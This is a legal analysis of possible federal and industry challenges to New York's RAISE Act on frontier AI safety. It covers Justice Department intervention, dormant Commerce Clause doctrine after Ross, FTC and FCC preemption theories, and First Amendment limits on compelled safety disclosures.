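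A company that delays suing weakens only its request for quick relief. It could still sue in January or later, or wait until Attorney General Letitia James sued it and argue then that the act is unconstitutional. In the meantime it would have to comply or risk the penalties.

### What the record suggests for New York

The equal protection argument against Colorado's law won't work against the RAISE Act, because the act does not require developers to prevent unequal results between groups and has no exemption for diversity. Without an equal protection claim, the Justice Department could not use the Civil Rights Act to intervene. It would have to convince the judge that the United States has an interest at stake, or ask for permission to join the case.

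The Justice Department could easily file a statement of interest like the one in Minnesota, and its complaint about a patchwork of state laws applies to New York at least as well. Its comparison with federal law would be weaker here because Congress has not passed a frontier safety law.

In both AI cases, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had started. It might not find a company's suit to join in New York. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act when Hochul signed it, so it would look odd for either to sue over it a year later. xAI is the more plausible plaintiff, since it is probably a large frontier developer and has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over AI laws since December 2025. The California suit is about a law on disclosing training data, not SB 53. If no company sues, the department would have to bring its own case, which it does not appear to have done against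 any state's AI law so far.

The Justice Department has sued states over other issues. On 3 December 2026 it sued Illinois for the second time over in-state tuition for immigrants who are in the country illegally, and it has won a permanent injunction against California laws that restricted federal law enforcement operations. But federal statutes limit such tuition benefits, and the California laws affected federal officers. The RAISE Act gives the department neither basis for a suit.

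In November the Justice Department created a second AI task force, separate from the one Bondi set up. Its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026). On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at AI companies. In the department's *Department of Justice Super Intelligence Task Force Issues Guidance for Corporate Compliance* (2026), the task force's co-chair, Stephen Weiss, urges companies to limit what AI agents may do, monitor them in real time and "welcome independent testing". Large developers have to cover some of the same topics in their New York frameworks. The department could still argue that a state has no right to require this, but it would find it harder to dismiss the frameworks entirely as red tape.

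SB 53 is probably a better guide to New York's chances than Colorado or Minnesota. It is the model for the amended RAISE Act, it has been in force for eleven months, and the White House had it in mind from the start, since the leaked draft of Trump's order attacked it by name. If the Justice Department has not challenged it in that time, a federal suit against New York in January looks less likely than the order's language suggests. That could change quickly if Commerce published its list with the RAISE Act on it, or if xAI sued New York as well.

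## Whether the law burdens interstate commerce unconstitutionally

Trump's order lists interstate commerce first among the grounds for lawsuits, but the Justice Department left it out of the Colorado case. Evans and Langworthy raised it against the RAISE Act in their letter to Lutnick, and xAI raised it against Colorado's law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI argued that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states because its law applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident. Colorado replaced the law before the judge could rule on that argument.

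The dormant Commerce Clause rests on the theory that the framers wanted a single national market. Federal trial judges in New York must follow the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Under its precedent, a state law violates the clause if it discriminates against interstate commerce in favour of local business, controls commerce that takes place entirely outside the state, or burdens interstate commerce far more than its local benefits justify. In *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit considered all three grounds in a challenge to a New York gun law, and the law survived.

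### The pork case

Challenges of this kind became harder to win after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California's Proposition 12 banned the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so producers in other states would bear most of the cost. Two farming groups sued but conceded that the law treated Californian and outside producers alike, and the lower courts dismissed the case without a trial. New York's law is fairly similar in that a big state sets conditions on a product that companies mostly make elsewhere.

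The producers first argued for an almost automatic rule against any state law that has the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. They based this on three older cases, including one in which Connecticut had made beer merchants affirm that they charged no more there than in neighbouring states. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, read those cases as being about protectionism and refused to extend them, since nearly every state law has some effect beyond its borders. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* notes that the justices were unanimous on this point.

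The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under the test from that case, called Pike balancing, a law that looks even-handed fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The word "putative" helps states, because they usually get credit for benefits they can plausibly claim but can't yet prove.

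On Pike balancing the justices split into four groups:

| Justices | Could a court weigh these costs against these benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the claim continue |

The producers lost five to four, although six justices thought that courts could do the weighing and five thought that the burden was substantial. So Pike balancing is still law, but it isn't clear which opinion lower courts should follow. In a16z's panel discussion *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, recorded before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina says there is an argument that the view of only four justices controls. On that view, a law doesn't substantially burden commerce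 if companies can comply by changing how they do business.

### The challengers' case

*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) makes the fullest argument against New York. It was published on behalf of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) three months before the signing. The firm has a direct interest in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups and helped fund the super PAC that campaigned against the act.

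Perault and Ramaswamy's argument depends on how companies make and sell AI. A pork producer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but an AI company typically trains a model once, at great expense, and offers it everywhere. It can't sensibly write a safety framework that covers the model only in New York, and Perault and Ramaswamy think a company that tried would probably violate the law. Most of the companies that the act is likely to cover have their headquarters in California, so New York would be making people there account for decisions they make in California about computers that may be in another state. If a company can't separate its New York business from the rest, New York's terms apply across the country, including to people who can't vote in New York.

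The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* similarly argues that AI is more closely connected to interstate commerce than the products of the agricultural and industrial eras were. That describes the industry accurately, but the pork market was also national, and the Court still let California regulate what pork its shops could sell.

Some of a16z's objections are outdated because they addressed the June 2025 bill. Perault and Ramaswamy worried most about small companies with no lawyers on staff, but the amended act puts its heavier duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. They also warned that New York could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model that posed an unreasonable risk, but the legislature has since removed that provision. Another complaint still applies in a slightly different form. The June bill counted money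 spent on training anywhere in the world, and the final text counts computing and revenue anywhere in the world, so a company can cross either threshold without doing any more business in New York.

### Discrimination against companies from other states

A law that openly favours local business is almost always invalid. In August 2025 the Second Circuit ruled against New York over its licensing of cannabis shops, which gave priority to applicants with marijuana convictions under New York law. The plaintiffs were companies majority-owned by Californians. Judge Dennis Jacobs, writing for the majority, called the preference protectionist.

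The RAISE Act mostly does not discriminate against out-of-state companies. A large frontier developer has the same duties whether it is headquartered in San Francisco or Manhattan. IBM, based in Armonk, New York, would also have to register if it trained a large enough model. Even Perault and Ramaswamy give little weight to discrimination.

A law doesn't discriminate against interstate commerce just because out-of-state companies dominate the market it regulates, so the RAISE Act isn't discriminatory merely because most of the companies it covers are Californian. The gun makers made a similar argument, that the New York law they challenged was discriminatory because no wholly local gun industry existed and the burden fell on interstate companies. The Second Circuit held that precedent barred the claim.

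One provision does favour New York institutions on its face, and a judge might well question it. The act exempts academic research on AI by accredited colleges and universities "in New York state", along with the Empire AI consortium. If Columbia and Stanford each trained a frontier model for research and let people in New York use it, only Stanford would have to comply.

But the university exemption is unlikely to help a company challenge the law. No university is known to have trained a model above the threshold. The Supreme Court also said in *General Motors v. Tracy* (1997) that discrimination claims usually require a comparison between similar, competing businesses, and university laboratories barely compete with OpenAI. If a court did object, the severability clause would let it strike the exemption alone, which would subject universities to the law without relieving OpenAI of its obligations.

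### Control of conduct outside New York

New York's best answer to the charge that it regulates activity in other states is the RAISE Act's scope clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". DLA Piper (2025) points out that California's SB 53 has no such language about activity in California.

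A link of this kind was enough in the gun case. New York's gun law lets people sue gun companies that knowingly or recklessly endanger the public, even companies that do no business in New York. The law applies only if a company contributed to a dangerous condition in New York or made, marketed or sold its products there. The Second Circuit found that connection sufficient, despite the gun makers' argument that the law unconstitutionally regulated beyond the state's borders. All the companies that sued were shipping guns or ammunition into the state. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court rejects gunmakers' challenge to New York liability law* (2026), so the decision stands.

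A developer that sells subscriptions in New York would find it hard to distinguish itself from those gun makers. Still, the scope clause has a weakness, because it specifies where a model must be but not where the regulated conduct must take place. Once a model is available in New York, the developer's duties also apply outside the state. It has to report an incident in Texas and follow its own framework in its California laboratory.

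The California law in *Ross* regulated the sale of pork inside California. By Mezzina's account, *Ross* left undecided whether a state could instead ban cruel pig farming anywhere, so long as some of the pork later reached that state. He thinks such a law would still raise serious questions, because it would regulate the farm directly. The RAISE Act is worded rather like that hypothetical law. It orders the developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, rather than banning the sale in New York of models without one.

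The difference may be mostly one of drafting, since a developer that keeps a model out of New York has no obligations to the state for that model. Each developer also writes its own framework, so New York doesn't dictate how a developer in San Francisco trains a model or what the model can do.

The registration requirement also applies only in New York. William Jay, another of the panel's lawyers, criticised laws that forbid a company to market a model anywhere until it has filed papers with one state, calling this the camel's nose in the tent. Under the amended act, an unregistered large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in New York, but it could still release the model in the other forty-nine states.

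#### What remains of the rule

Courts disagree about how much of the rule against outside control survived *Ross*. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and several neighbouring states, barred Minnesota from applying a law against steep drug prices to certain out-of-state manufacturers. The Fourth Circuit had ruled against a similar Maryland law in 2018. The O'Neill Institute's *A Setback for Prescription Drug Pricing* describes the Minnesota ruling, and the Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* covers several such disputes.

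In its own drug case, the Second Circuit refused in January 2026 to block Connecticut's price cap while a group of wholesalers challenged it, as reported in Law360's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Boughton et al*. Connecticut argued in its March brief in *Healthcare Distribution Alliance v. Boughton* (2026) that its cap doesn't directly regulate sales in other states, so it wouldn't violate even the older and stricter version of the rule. A ruling for the wholesalers would encourage opponents of the RAISE Act. But unlike the drug laws, which control the price of a sale, the RAISE Act sets no terms for a sale between a Californian developer and a customer in Ohio.

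Older cases about the internet are less favorable to New York. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge in Manhattan blocked a New York law against sending indecent material to minors online, partly because it would have governed websites all over the country. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in *American Booksellers Foundation v. Dean* (2003), ruling against a Vermont law on sexual material online. The judges said a state would have difficulty regulating the internet without projecting its law into other states, and they suspected that the internet might need a single national rule.

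That resembles the present argument about AI. However, the Vermont decision is more than twenty years old, and websites can now tell roughly where a visitor is. Mezzina cites a California law that required captions on online video. CNN objected, and California replied that the company could detect Californian visitors and show captions only to them. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes Trump's order as at odds with how the doctrine has evolved.

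Location technology doesn't solve the problem for open models. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block New York addresses, but a company that publishes a model's weights can't control where people run them. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that such a developer could prohibit use in New York and still fall under the act because someone else ran the model there. Mezzina thinks courts will ask whether a developer aimed its conduct at the state, but the act's phrase "operating in whole or in part" doesn't require that.

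#### The difficulty of attacking the whole law

The gun case also shows how hard it would be to win an early challenge to the act. Courts usually treat a suit brought before any enforcement as a challenge to the whole law, which succeeds only if the law is invalid in every situation. The gun makers described hypothetical companies that the law might treat unfairly, and the judges answered that such companies could sue later over their own circumstances. OpenAI could hardly argue that New York has no connection to a product OpenAI sells to New Yorkers, and that single valid application would defeat a challenge to the entire act under this theory.

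### The burden on commerce

Pike balancing avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on where the conduct takes place, but it creates others. In the Second Circuit, a challenger has to show that a law burdens interstate commerce more than local commerce, and then that the extra burden is clearly excessive. The RAISE Act would cost a New York developer about as much as a California developer, so the extra burden might be close to zero, leaving the judge nothing to weigh against the law's local benefits.

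The Center for Progressive Reform's *Taming Dormant Commerce Clause* interprets *Ross* to mean that courts should hesitate to use the balancing test unless a law burdens interstate transport or harms outsiders in a way that suggests hidden protectionism. National Review (2023) wrote that the justices had missed a chance to overrule the test, which it called vague and standardless. A developer relying on the test would probably argue that AI services resemble interstate transport.

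The transport cases show what a serious burden looks like. Iowa banned 65-foot trailers that neighbouring states allowed, so haulage companies had to drive around Iowa or move their loads onto smaller trucks at the border. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1981, after Iowa failed to show that the longer trailers were any more dangerous. Requiring a developer to publish a safety report online doesn't delay the use of its model in other states.

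#### Two deadlines for one incident

Suppose a developer in San Francisco identifies a critical safety incident at 9:00 on a Monday, involving a model that is also available in New York. New York requires a report within 72 hours, by 9:00 on Thursday. California allows 15 days, as Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains, so its deadline is Tuesday of the week after next. The company can meet both deadlines by sending the same report to both states on Wednesday.

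New York requires that report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report when it learns more. Still, the shorter deadline means engineers may have to write to regulators while they are working out what went wrong. It also means that New York's timetable governs in practice, which the challengers object to.

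But the company hasn't had to break one state's law to obey the other's. It would have to if California prohibited any report before the tenth day, because no date would then satisfy both states. Truckers faced a similar conflict in the 1950s, when Illinois required curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones. A truck travelling between the two states had to change its mudguards on the way. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule.

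Courts treat contradictory duties differently from cumulative ones because contradictory duties can divide the national market along state lines, while cumulative duties make that market more expensive to serve. In *Ross*, Gorsuch accepted that expense as normal, writing that companies that choose to sell in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2023). The RAISE Act describes its duties as cumulative with those under other laws.

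The same reasoning weakens a16z's point that a company can't write a framework for New York alone. If the company can publish one framework that satisfies every state, it doesn't need to divide its operations, and making a single product for the whole country keeps the cost down.

Even small duties would be a real nuisance if developers had to register, pay a fee and file quarterly summaries in all fifty states, whether or not the requirements conflicted. In the Connecticut beer case, the Supreme Court said judges should consider what would happen if many states passed similar laws. After *Ross*, it is unclear how much that matters when a law doesn't discriminate, and a judge might be reluctant to hold New York responsible for laws that other states haven't passed.

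#### What evidence could change the result

The Second Circuit rejected the gun makers' Pike balancing argument partly because they had no figures to support their prediction that the law would destabilise their industry.

Andreessen Horowitz has more or less admitted that opponents of state AI laws have the same difficulty. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, write that judges almost never have the data to compare costs with benefits. They also ask how far costs must exceed benefits, since a law that costs $2 for each $1 of benefit may not be "clearly excessive". They hoped that federal officials would produce some of the missing evidence while carrying out Trump's order. The overdue Commerce list could have been a start, but it would come from an administration that wants to eliminate the laws.

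Useful evidence would have to isolate the costs that New York's law adds. A large developer already prepares frameworks and reports for California, so the relevant figure is what it spends on New York's tighter incident deadline, registration and fee, which is probably modest. The four dissenters in *Ross* thought a cost increase of 9.2 percent might be enough to let the pork producers' case continue. (Perault and Ramaswamy say the four would have struck down Proposition 12, but they voted only to send the case back.) For a company with revenue of $500 million, 9.2 percent of revenue is $46 million a year. New York's additional paperwork seems unlikely to cost nearly that much.

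A developer would have a stronger case if it could prove that the act changes its product for everyone. Internal records might show that New York's requirements delayed a release nationwide, or that a company stopped publishing open weights because it couldn't keep them out of the state. The case would also be stronger if DIGIT adopted a reporting rule that another state's law makes impossible to follow. Any of these burdens would be closer to the one on trucks at the Iowa border than legal fees are.

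As for the law's benefits, Perault and Ramaswamy argue that paperwork doesn't make AI safer and that a malicious developer could fill in the forms and cause harm anyway. They are right that nobody has measured how many accidents such disclosures prevent. But New York could answer that early warning is a benefit in itself, especially if an accident might kill more than fifty people. A judge could find the cost of a report acceptable without believing that such an accident was likely.

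### The strongest theory

The challengers' strongest theory is that the act controls conduct outside the state, but it is likely to help only a few of them. The theory doesn't require the cost evidence that they lack. The Second Circuit still recognises it, and a developer could cite that court's Vermont decision. The best plaintiff would be a company that publishes open weights, has no office or customers in New York, and comes under the act because someone in Buffalo downloaded the model. Jay suggests that such a company could also invoke the Constitution's guarantee of due process, which may prevent a state from punishing people for conduct with which it has no valid connection. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, draws on a wider set of constitutional provisions in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025).

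Even if that company won, the court would probably protect only it and others in the same position. OpenAI, Anthropic and anyone else with paying customers in New York would still have to comply.

New York could also address the problem before anyone sues by having DIGIT adopt a rule that covers a developer only if it offers its model to people in New York or develops or runs it there. The state would give up very little, since the companies it most wants to hear from already sell there. Allon Kedem, the third lawyer on the a16z panel, notes that state courts sometimes read a broad law narrowly to avoid a constitutional problem.

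## Whether federal agencies can override the law without Congress

Preemption requires an act of Congress, unlike a Commerce Clause challenge. Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so Trump asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to work from older statutes. The FTC has drafted a theory that doesn't fit the RAISE Act. The FCC's task fits the act closely, but the agency probably has no power to carry it out.

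### Express, field and conflict preemption

Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. The federal cigarette labelling law, for example, bars most state health-based rules on advertising for correctly labelled cigarettes.

Without such a clause, a judge has to infer what Congress intended. Field preemption means that Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. The Supreme Court has called these cases rare. Interstate wholesale sales of natural gas are one example, because Congress gave a federal energy commission exclusive control over them.

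Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both the federal and state laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. The obstacle test is looser because a judge has to decide what Congress's purposes were and how much interference is too much.

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court applied the rule that agencies can preempt state law only within their statutory powers. The FCC had tried to control how fast telephone companies could write off their equipment when states set local phone rates, and the Court ruled against it. The Court wrote that "an agency literally has no power to act", let alone override a state, until Congress grants that power.

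Judges also presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. In consumer protection cases, the Second Circuit requires "compelling evidence" that it did.

No federal statute currently forbids states to regulate frontier AI safety, so the RAISE Act faces no express preemption. Field preemption is also implausible, because federal law hardly regulates frontier models. Unless Congress passes a new law, an agency would have to show that the act conflicts with existing federal law.

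### The FTC's accuracy statement

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. Trump asked the FTC to explain when this ban preempts state laws that make companies alter a model's truthful outputs.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is only a proposal. The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on it. They released it on 1 July, nearly four months late. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the release came hours before a holiday weekend.

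The FTC's premise is that AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer that technology and resources allow. It argues that customers reasonably believe this, so a company that secretly steers its model towards an ideological goal deceives them. The FTC does not treat mistakes caused by the limits of the technology as deception.

A company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing. But according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, so a line in the terms of service might not be enough.

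The FTC concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues that a state law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The FTC seems to worry that a developer who may have to pay for discriminatory results will quietly adjust the model's answers to be safe. It sees a similar problem in the version that replaced Colorado's law in May, which may make developers liable for what their customers do with the product.

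#### The objections

Even if the FTC is right about deception, it hasn't shown a conflict. Colorado doesn't require developers to hide adjustments, so a developer could make one, tell users about it, and obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might fall back on the obstacle argument and say that laws like Colorado's make secret distortion more likely. That argument would be weak, because it would invalidate a state law on the ground that some companies might respond to it by breaking a federal one.

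The other problem is that a policy statement isn't law. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026), the three advocacy groups point out that the FTC Act distinguishes general statements of policy from rules that define unlawful practices. A statement tells the public how the FTC plans to enforce the law. A judge may find its reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

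The groups also examine the only case the FTC cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). Michigan lost that case because Congress had given federal regulators comprehensive control over interstate gas pipelines. Section 5 is a general ban on cheating customers and gives the FTC no comparable control over AI.

They find a closer parallel in the FCC's own history. In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement with four principles of internet freedom, and in 2008 it tried to enforce them against Comcast for interfering with file-sharing. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the order, writing, "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy."

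In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the FTC of trying to scare companies out of complying with state laws. EPIC thinks a company is more likely to deceive consumers by breaking those laws than by following them. Twenty other attorneys general, including New York's Letitia James, joined the comment of the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), which argues that only Congress and the courts can decide that federal law overrides state law.

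Some free-market groups disagree with the FTC. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) says that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law". The Washington Legal Foundation asked the FTC to withdraw the statement too, but its *In re Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives free speech and innovation as the reasons. MLex, a regulatory news service, also reported doubts among people who want preemption.

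The FTC would have a stronger legal case if it issued a formal rule. In the 1980s it banned some harsh debt collection tactics that certain states allowed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that the FTC had been careful to override state law only where it directly conflicted with the rule. But IAPP estimates that such a rule takes about seven years to make, so one begun now would arrive around 2033.

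Comments on the proposed statement closed on 31 July, and the FTC doesn't seem to have adopted a final version since.

#### The theory applied to New York

The RAISE Act regulates what a developer tells the public and the state about its models, and doesn't require a model to change a truthful answer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF say that transparency laws in general require companies to provide more accurate information, which is not deception. A company that lied about its safety testing could violate both the RAISE Act and Section 5.

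An inventive challenger might still try this argument, because New York law indirectly helps keep some true answers from users. A large developer's framework has to describe how the company reduces catastrophic risk, which in practice often includes training the model to refuse certain questions, such as how to make a virus more contagious. If the developer dropped that safeguard without first changing its framework, it would break the law.

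This argument fails by the FTC's own standard. The developer chose the safeguard and published it, and a user who gets a refusal can see that the model is withholding information. The attorneys general note that many leading companies already try to stop their models from helping with weapons of mass destruction, and they deny that this makes the models less accurate. A safeguard that secretly gave wrong answers to users who seemed suspicious would be much closer to what the FTC objects to, but New York doesn't require one.

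Even a final statement would therefore do little to help a developer against James in court. The developer would have to argue that publishing a safety report misleads its customers.

### The FCC's disclosure standard

Trump instructed the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt state laws. In theory, this threatens the RAISE Act more directly, because nearly all of the act concerns reporting and disclosure. If the FCC had the power, it could require a short safety summary from each developer and declare that any state that required more was obstructing a uniform national standard.

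A federal standard would conflict with New York's law only if the FCC set a maximum as well as a minimum for disclosure. Otherwise, a developer could file one report with the FCC and a longer one with New York. DIGIT can also accept a sufficiently strict federal standard for incident reports.

The chairman's ninety days to open the proceeding start only when Commerce publishes its list, which it doesn't appear to have done. Trump presumably tied the deadline to the list so that the FCC would know which laws its standard should displace. If the list came out on 15 December 2026, the FCC would have until 15 March 2027 to open the proceeding, and would then need time for public comments and a decision. The RAISE Act will be in force before the proceeding could finish.

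Nothing in the order stops the chairman from starting early, but he doesn't seem to have done so. The FCC didn't respond when Axios asked for comment on the missed deadlines in April.

The FCC had taken an interest in state AI laws before Trump signed the order, as part of an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks. In December 2025, within days of the order, 23 state attorneys general objected (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2025). The FCC had not proposed a disclosure standard, so they were opposing FCC preemption in general.

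The attorneys general base their argument on a distinction in the Communications Act of 1934, as Congress amended it in 1996. A telecommunications service carries a customer's messages unchanged, as a telephone line does, while an information service stores, processes or generates information. The FCC can regulate telecommunications services much like public utilities but has far less power over information services. The attorneys general say AI tools are plainly information services because they generate and transform information, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. They argue that the FCC can't preempt state laws in areas it can't regulate.

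They also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF make the same objection to the FTC.

### New York's earlier fight over broadband

The best precedent for the attorneys general is the Second Circuit's decision in *New York State Telecommunications Association, Inc. v. James* (2024), which concerned New York's Affordable Broadband Act. The 2021 law makes internet providers offer low-income households a connection of 25 megabits per second for at most $15 a month, or 200 megabits per second for at most $20. These caps can rise every few years, and the state can exempt providers with 20,000 households or fewer.

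Trade groups for the providers sued, and in June 2021 a federal judge on Long Island blocked the law. The judge agreed that federal law left no room for state regulation in the field and that New York's prices conflicted with a 2018 FCC order. In April 2024 the Second Circuit reversed the ruling, two to one.

On field preemption, Judge Alison Nathan wrote for the majority that the Communications Act gives the FCC broad but not exclusive authority over interstate communications. She pointed out that many states, including New York, regulated cable television prices when federal regulation of cable was light.

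The conflict argument is more relevant to AI. In 2018 the FCC classified broadband as an information service, which freed providers from utility-style regulation but left the FCC with no power over their prices. The trade groups said New York was obstructing this policy of light regulation. Nathan answered that the FCC could not stop states from regulating a subject over which it "itself lacks regulatory authority".

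The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2024, so the decision binds federal trial judges in New York.

#### From broadband to AI models

Much of this reasoning also applies to AI. Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy, much as the FCC wanted light regulation of broadband in 2018, and the Second Circuit held that such a policy can't displace state law unless the agency has power to regulate. The FCC's position on AI is arguably weaker, because broadband is at least communication by wire, which Congress put the FCC in charge of, while several duties in the RAISE Act concern what happens inside a developer's own offices, such as the theft of a model's weights or the risks of using a model internally.

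The FCC's best reply is that the broadband case was about prices, and that disclosure is different. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit let the FCC keep a rule that made internet providers disclose how they manage traffic, even though it agreed that broadband could be an information service. The FCC might look for a similar statutory basis for rules on AI companies. But in the same decision, the court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on stricter state rules because no statute authorised it. The court left the FCC free to argue later that a particular state law conflicted with its order.

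Lyons, in *Second Circuit Preemption Decision Likely Won’t Save New York Broadband Rate Regulation*, called the Second Circuit's decision well written but thought it took too narrow a view of conflict preemption. WLF's *N.Y. State Telecomm. Ass’n v. James* (2024) warned that the court's reasoning would let states impose onerous rules on email and text messaging. If that is right, it would presumably let them regulate AI services too.

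#### Agency power since *Loper Bright*

When the Second Circuit decided the broadband case, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement two months later in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, and an ambiguity doesn't by itself give an agency power. Congress can still grant an agency discretion, but it has given the FCC none over AI models.

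In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, relied on *Loper Bright* to reject the FCC's attempt to reclassify broadband as a telecommunications service. Classifying chatbots that way would be even harder to defend.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial judges in civil enforcement cases don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of a statute. A developer that stopped reporting to New York because of an FCC order would be relying on a judge to agree with the FCC about the agency's powers. If the judge disagreed, a large developer could be fined.

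## Whether required safety disclosures violate the First Amendment

A developer that sues on free speech grounds has to show that New York is unlawfully compelling it to speak. Nearly every duty in the RAISE Act involves telling the public or the state something. The developer doesn't need an act of Congress, an agency rule or figures on compliance costs. Trump's order also names disclosure laws that violate the First Amendment as candidates for the Commerce list.

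Speech claims also have a procedural advantage, because a single valid application isn't enough to save the whole law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, said in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that a challenger can win if a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones.

Courts also treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, which makes a late request for an injunction less likely to fail. In the case behind the Second Circuit's *Volokh v. James* (2025), law professor Eugene Volokh and two online platforms sued on 1 December 2022, two days before a New York law on online hate took effect. A trial judge blocked the law in February 2023. A court might be similarly patient with a developer that sued over speech in late December, but a judge in Minnesota criticised xAI's delay despite its speech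 claim.

### Three levels of review

The outcome of a compelled speech case depends heavily on which test the judge applies. The default is strict scrutiny, because forcing people to say something changes the content of their speech. States rarely meet this test, which requires them to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Commercial speech, which at its core means speech that proposes a sale, gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), a law regulating it must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. Lawyers call this intermediate scrutiny.

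The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require such ads to mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Second Circuit has used this test to uphold calorie counts on chain restaurant menus and labels on lamps that contain mercury. The restaurants objected to the city's focus on calories, but the court held that the counts were still factual.

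In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the lenient *Zauderer* test. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply the test, partly because the notice wasn't about the centres' own services and partly because abortion is a controversial topic.

Courts may consider AI catastrophe controversial even though it is less divisive than abortion. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that courts have since found controversy in scientific disagreement. They have struck down mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disputed the danger. Experts also disagree about how likely an AI model is to help someone kill more than fifty people.

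### Reports on hate speech

A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on whether and how they defined certain categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and on what they did about such content. X, formerly Twitter, sued in 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and declined to block the law. On 4 September 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny.

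California had defended the law as a measure requiring transparency about a product. The judges answered that the subject of the required disclosure matters. A platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, they wrote, but its "opinions about and reasons for those policies are different in character and kind". They didn't decide whether California could require a company to disclose its terms of service and describe generally how it enforces them.

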